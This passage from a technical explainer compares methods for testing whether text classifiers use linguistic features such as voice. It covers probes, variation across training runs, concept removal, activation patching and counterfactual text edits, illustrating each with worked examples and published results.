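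The last layer needs the most careful checking because its output is the input to the classification layer. Using the structural probe, Merchant and colleagues found small losses after fine-tuning on MNLI and SQuAD, most noticeable in the last layer. *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* found the same pattern in classifiers that predict a writer's first language, and La Malfa and colleagues saw syntax scores decline during sentiment training.

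A classifier's design can also make it unnecessary to encode a feature. *Polarity Classification with Multitask Learning Syntax Augmentation* (2026) used linear probes to recover grammatical relations from sentiment classifiers. The probes scored 0.462 on the ordinary classifier, which the paper attributes to the words alone. They scored 0.298 on a version that received the relation labels as an extra input, probably because it no longer had to encode the relations itself. That version still classified sentiment competitively, so good results on the main task don't guarantee that a classifier has kept the grammatical relations.

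If a feature survives fine-tuning, that doesn't show that the classifier uses it either. Merchant and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuned models relied on shortcuts, and suggest that linguistic features may remain in the vectors without always affecting the predictions.

### Differences between training runs

Repeating BERT's pre-training changed the edge-probing scores by only about one point. But models with similar scores can still differ greatly. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pre-trained BERT-base 25 times, varying the starting weights and the order of the training data. In one experiment, they froze the vectors and trained a small network on them to decide who a pronoun refers to, much as one would train a probe. Its accuracy was close to 62.6% whichever run the vectors came from.

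The researchers also measured gender bias as the correlation between the network's treatment of each occupation and the real share of men and women in it. This correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across pre-training runs, so equally accurate networks relied to very different degrees on a correlated cue, the typical gender of an occupation.

A claim about BERT in general has to allow for chance in the choice of both runs and test items. Sellam and colleagues do this by repeatedly drawing random samples of both, with replacement, and recalculating the result each time. When they compared two ways of reducing the gender bias, the better method came out worse in 0.5% of the samples if they resampled only the runs, but in 13.2% if they resampled the test items too, so a researcher who ignored the choice of test items would have been far too confident.

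A probe trained on one run will probably fail on another. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes for nine tasks, including dependency relations and coreference, on five of these runs. The probes' scores differed only slightly between runs, but the directions they used were more than 80° apart, where 90° means that they have nothing in common. The runs could still encode the same grammatical structure in rotated form. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty pre-training runs of newer language models, also found that linguistic information stayed similar across runs.

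Fine-tuning adds variation. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found that 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT had similar test scores but generalized very differently. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (2023) points out that copies with the same score may differ in their individual predictions and their vectors.

The editor should therefore train the probe on vectors from the classifier that marked the sentence as hard to read. A probe trained on the original BERT shows at most that the information was present before fine-tuning. To support a claim about BERT classifiers in general, a researcher would have to repeat the whole procedure, including training the probe, for several pre-training and fine-tuning runs.

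### How a perfect probe can mislead an intervention

Suppose that the editor does this and the new probe makes no mistakes. It might seem safe to remove the probe's direction from the vectors and see whether the classifier's output changes. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that it isn't. Their proof makes the following assumptions:

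- The vectors are frozen and consist of two separate parts, z_m for the classifier's main task and z_p for the concept, such as voice.
- A linear probe could predict the concept perfectly from z_p alone.
- Training maximises the probe's margin, which is the distance from its boundary to the nearest example. The vectors are centred on zero, so the boundary passes through zero.
- For the examples nearest to the boundary of the ideal probe, which uses only z_p, a linear probe could also predict the concept from z_m.

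Under these assumptions, the trained probe is

c(z) = w_p · z_p + w_m · z_m, with w_m ≠ 0

In other words, the probe gives some weight to the main task's features even though it doesn't need them.

In an invented example, each sentence has two numbers, m for difficulty and p for voice. The classifier labels a sentence as hard if m is above zero and does not use p.

| Sentence | m | p | m after removing the probe's direction | New label |
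|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard passive | 1 | 1 | 0 | Undecided |
| Hard passive | 1 | 3 | −1 | Easy (wrong) |
| Easy passive | −1 | 3 | −2 | Easy |
| Easy active | −1 | −1 | 0 | Undecided |
| Easy active | −1 | −3 | 1 | Hard (wrong) |
| Hard active | 1 | −3 | 2 | Hard |

The ideal probe for voice uses only p, and the nearest examples are 1 away from its boundary. A tilted probe with the direction (0.71, 0.71), which weights m and p equally, also labels all six sentences correctly, but its nearest examples are 1.41 away. Training that maximises the margin therefore produces the tilted probe.

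The general proof relies on the fact that a slight tilt barely reduces the weight on p. The direction (0.14, 0.99) still puts nearly all the weight on p, but it moves the two nearest examples from a distance of 1 to 1.13. Some other examples move closer to the boundary, but they started far enough away.

Removing the tilted direction changes m to (m − p)/2, so the first number now depends on voice. The classifier labelled all six sentences correctly before the removal, but now it labels two correctly and two incorrectly, and leaves two undecided. Amnesic probing counts such a drop as evidence that the classifier uses voice, but this classifier never did. Comparing the drop with those caused by removing random directions would probably not reveal the error, because a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions is unlikely to be closely related to difficulty.

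Kumar and colleagues also prove that later rounds of INLP, the removal method used in amnesic probing, can't undo this mixing. Enough rounds can reduce the vectors to zero.

The lemma proves only that w_m isn't zero, so it may be small. Real vectors rarely split so neatly into two parts, and real probes don't always maximise the margin, although logistic regression approaches the same solution if trained long enough on perfectly separable data. The removal method also matters. In the example, mean projection would remove a direction proportional to (1, 7), which tilts much less, and all six labels would stay correct.

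### Damage to classifiers that ignored the concept

Kumar and colleagues tested their predictions on real data, where the assumptions might not hold. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on data in which the concept never varied, so using it could not help the classifier. One classifier predicted whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Two others classified tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept. A fourth, simpler classifier detected number words in artificial text, with sentence length as the concept.

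They then used INLP to remove the concept, with probes trained on data in which the concept and the main label were correlated to different degrees. If the classifiers ignored the concept, removing it should have made no difference. But the contradiction classifier fell to chance accuracy at every level of correlation above zero, and the classifiers for tweets fell below 60%.

These final figures exaggerate the problem for amnesic probing, which stops once new probes no longer detect the concept. But harm could appear early. With the artificial text, at one level of correlation, about seven rounds of removing length made the classifier more dependent on it, so that changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's probability by about 25 percentage points.

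Balancing the probe's training data should help, since the contradiction classifier did not collapse when negation and the main label were unrelated. For the editor, this means including equal numbers of hard and easy passives, and equal numbers of hard and easy actives. Balancing is not a complete solution, because the classifier for artificial text eventually collapsed even without a correlation.

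Kumar and colleagues also propose a spuriousness score, which compares a probe with a cleaner one on sentences that go against the correlation. For the voice probe, these are easy passives and hard actives:

ψ = | 1 − A / A* |

Here A is the probe's accuracy on these sentences, and A* is the accuracy of a probe trained only on sentences with the same difficulty label, so that difficulty can't help it. If A is 72% and A* is 90%, ψ is 0.2, a sign that the original probe relies partly on difficulty. This check takes little effort, and the editor should run it before removing anything.

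### Can patching avoid the problem?

Patching changes a vector by copying part of another input's vector into it. To patch sentence B from sentence A along a direction v of length 1, the researcher computes

h_B′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Distributed alignment search finds v without a probe, by searching for the direction whose patches change the model's output as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch can succeed even when the model doesn't normally use that direction.

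They illustrate this with a tiny network that turns an input x into the three numbers (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second number plus the third. The output is therefore always x. The first number varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third both varies with x and affects the output.

Patching the vector for x = 1 from the vector for x = 5, along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly the output for x = 5, although the patch doesn't change the third number. This happens because variation in the first number, which normally has no effect on the output, activates the second.

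Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences in which two people, say Mary and John, go to a shop and John then gives something to someone. The correct answer is Mary, the name that hasn't been repeated. They searched for directions that encode which name comes first, then removed from each direction the part that could not affect later calculations. If patching then stopped working, they took this as a sign of an illusion.

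| Location of the direction | Loss of the correct name's lead | Predictions reversed | Loss of lead, reduced direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units of one feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% | 13.5% |
| Vector passed between layers | 140.7% | 74.8% | 127.5% |

The lead is the difference between the model's scores for the two names, so a loss above 100% means the wrong name scores higher on average. Makelov and colleagues consider the first direction illusory and the second genuine.

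Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They applied the same test to the third number of the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries the input. When they removed the part of its direction that has no effect on the output, the patch gave 1.8 instead of 5. So a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also fails the test.

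Wu and colleagues also consider the search that produced the first direction in GPT-2 a failure, because that direction reversed only 4.2% of the predictions. They note that a loss of lead can be misleading, since lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the lead without changing the prediction. They repeated the search and got similar results, so the dispute is mostly about how to interpret them.

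Wu and colleagues are right that this test alone can't identify illusions, and that a direction that rarely reverses a prediction is a weak example of an illusion. But their reply doesn't show that a successful patch reveals how a model normally works. In the tiny network, the patch along the first two numbers succeeds every time. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the network's coordinates would swap the roles of the genuine and illusory directions, so this example can't settle which description is correct.

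A successful patch would show that a direction can change the label, but not that the classifier normally relies on it. The evidence would be stronger if the direction also worked on sentences not used to find it, and if it reversed labels instead of only shifting probabilities. Patching suits a complex feature when researchers can write many pairs of sentences that differ only in that feature. This is difficult for the passive, because active and passive versions also differ in word order and often in "was" and "by". The search could find a direction for any of these differences instead of for the passive itself.

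### Important words and grammatical annotations

Researchers can also measure which words matter to the classifier, then look up their grammar in a corpus that linguists have already annotated. This approach requires neither probes nor changes to the vectors. Beyer and Frassinelli (2025), in *Linguistic Features in German BERT*, applied it to a German BERT that sorts newspaper articles into eight topics. They used SHAP values, which estimate how much each token contributed to the classifier's decision, and kept the top 10% of tokens with positive values in correctly classified texts.

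Names were over-represented among these tokens for every topic except the environment. Words in relative clauses were under-represented for most topics. These comparisons use high-quality annotations of word class and clause structure, so they don't depend on a probe to recognise relative clauses correctly.

The most striking result concerns pairs of words. Beyer and Frassinelli found 5,360 cases in which an important token's head, the word it depends on in the parse tree, was also important. They estimated how many to expect by chance from the 46,043 important tokens in a corpus of 1,523,384:

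46,043 × 46,043 / 1,523,384 ≈ 1,392

The observed number is nearly four times as high, and they suggest that the classifier considers words in small syntactic clusters.

The calculation unrealistically assumes that every token has the same chance of being important, regardless of its neighbours. A first name and a surname are usually linked in the tree, and both may point to politics or sport. Words about the same topic also tend to appear close together, and nearby words are often linked. The expected number also depends on which texts are counted. The classifier got about 71% of the texts right, and if the corpus total includes the texts it got wrong, the expected number rises to about 1,950.

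A fairer baseline would use unlinked word pairs from the same texts, matched for word class and distance. Without it, the 5,360 pairs show that important words cluster, but not that the classifier uses syntax. No dependency type stood out significantly, and about 88% of the important tokens had a head that wasn't important. Although much of the corpus has gold-standard annotations, the dependency labels were produced semi-automatically and probably contain more errors.

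This approach works best for features that belong to particular words, such as case endings. It is harder to apply to features that depend on several words, because SHAP gives each token its own value. The editor could still use it by comparing "was" in passives like "was written" with "was" in actives like "was writing". If "was" pushes the classifier towards "hard to read" only in passives, the word alone can't explain the effect. The passives and actives would need to be similar in length and topic, and the result would still depend on how accurately SHAP measures a word's contribution.

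### Editing the text instead of the vectors

The most direct test is to change the text and run the classifier again. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, published in August 2026, automated this for shortcuts in text classifiers:

1. A language model proposes patterns that might act as shortcuts, such as a negation word in the second of two sentences. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
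2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label, in two separate parts of the data.
3. The classifier has to predict that label more often when the pattern is present, even in texts where the label is wrong.
4. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning.
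5. The researchers measure how much the classifier's probability for the label falls.

On MNLI, the procedure kept ten patterns for the last two steps. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six, and the result was the same in three training runs. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It raised the odds of the label "contradiction" tenfold in the data, yet neither model relied on it. A strong correlation in the data is therefore not enough to explain a classifier's decision, even when the code detects the pattern perfectly.

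For sentiment, Ravuru and Srivastava could test 13 patterns, and the edits confirmed none of them. They expected this, because sentiment words are part of what the task measures. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so they probably replaced one negative word with another. The result therefore shows that the classifier doesn't depend on those particular words when others express the same thing, not that it ignores sentiment words.

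In an audit of 100 edits, 94 kept the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't keep every other property of a text constant, and that removing several patterns at once exaggerates the effect of each. Their method also misses features that code can't detect in the text, such as topic or style.

Passives are too complex for a simple search pattern to find, but people can find and rewrite them by hand. This rewriting, too, may change more than the voice. To make "The proposal was rejected" active, the editor would have to add an agent and remove "was", as in "Someone rejected the proposal".

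A control edit can separate some of these effects. Suppose that rewriting 200 passives as actives lowers the average probability of "hard to read" by 0.20. The editor then replaces "was" with "got" in the original passives, so that "was rejected" becomes "got rejected". This removes "was" but keeps the passive. If it lowers the probability by 0.15, most of the original effect may have come from "was". If it lowers the probability by only 0.02, "was" is an unlikely explanation. However, "got" is less formal, which might itself affect the label.

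Edits work well for a complex feature when people can change it in natural sentences and control for the other cues that change with it. They are less suitable for metaphor, because a literal paraphrase usually changes the vocabulary too. Without a probe, edits can show the editor whether putting the sentence in the active voice would change its label, but not how the classifier represents a feature. An explanation that claims the classifier's vectors encode voice therefore also needs evidence from a probe or a patch.
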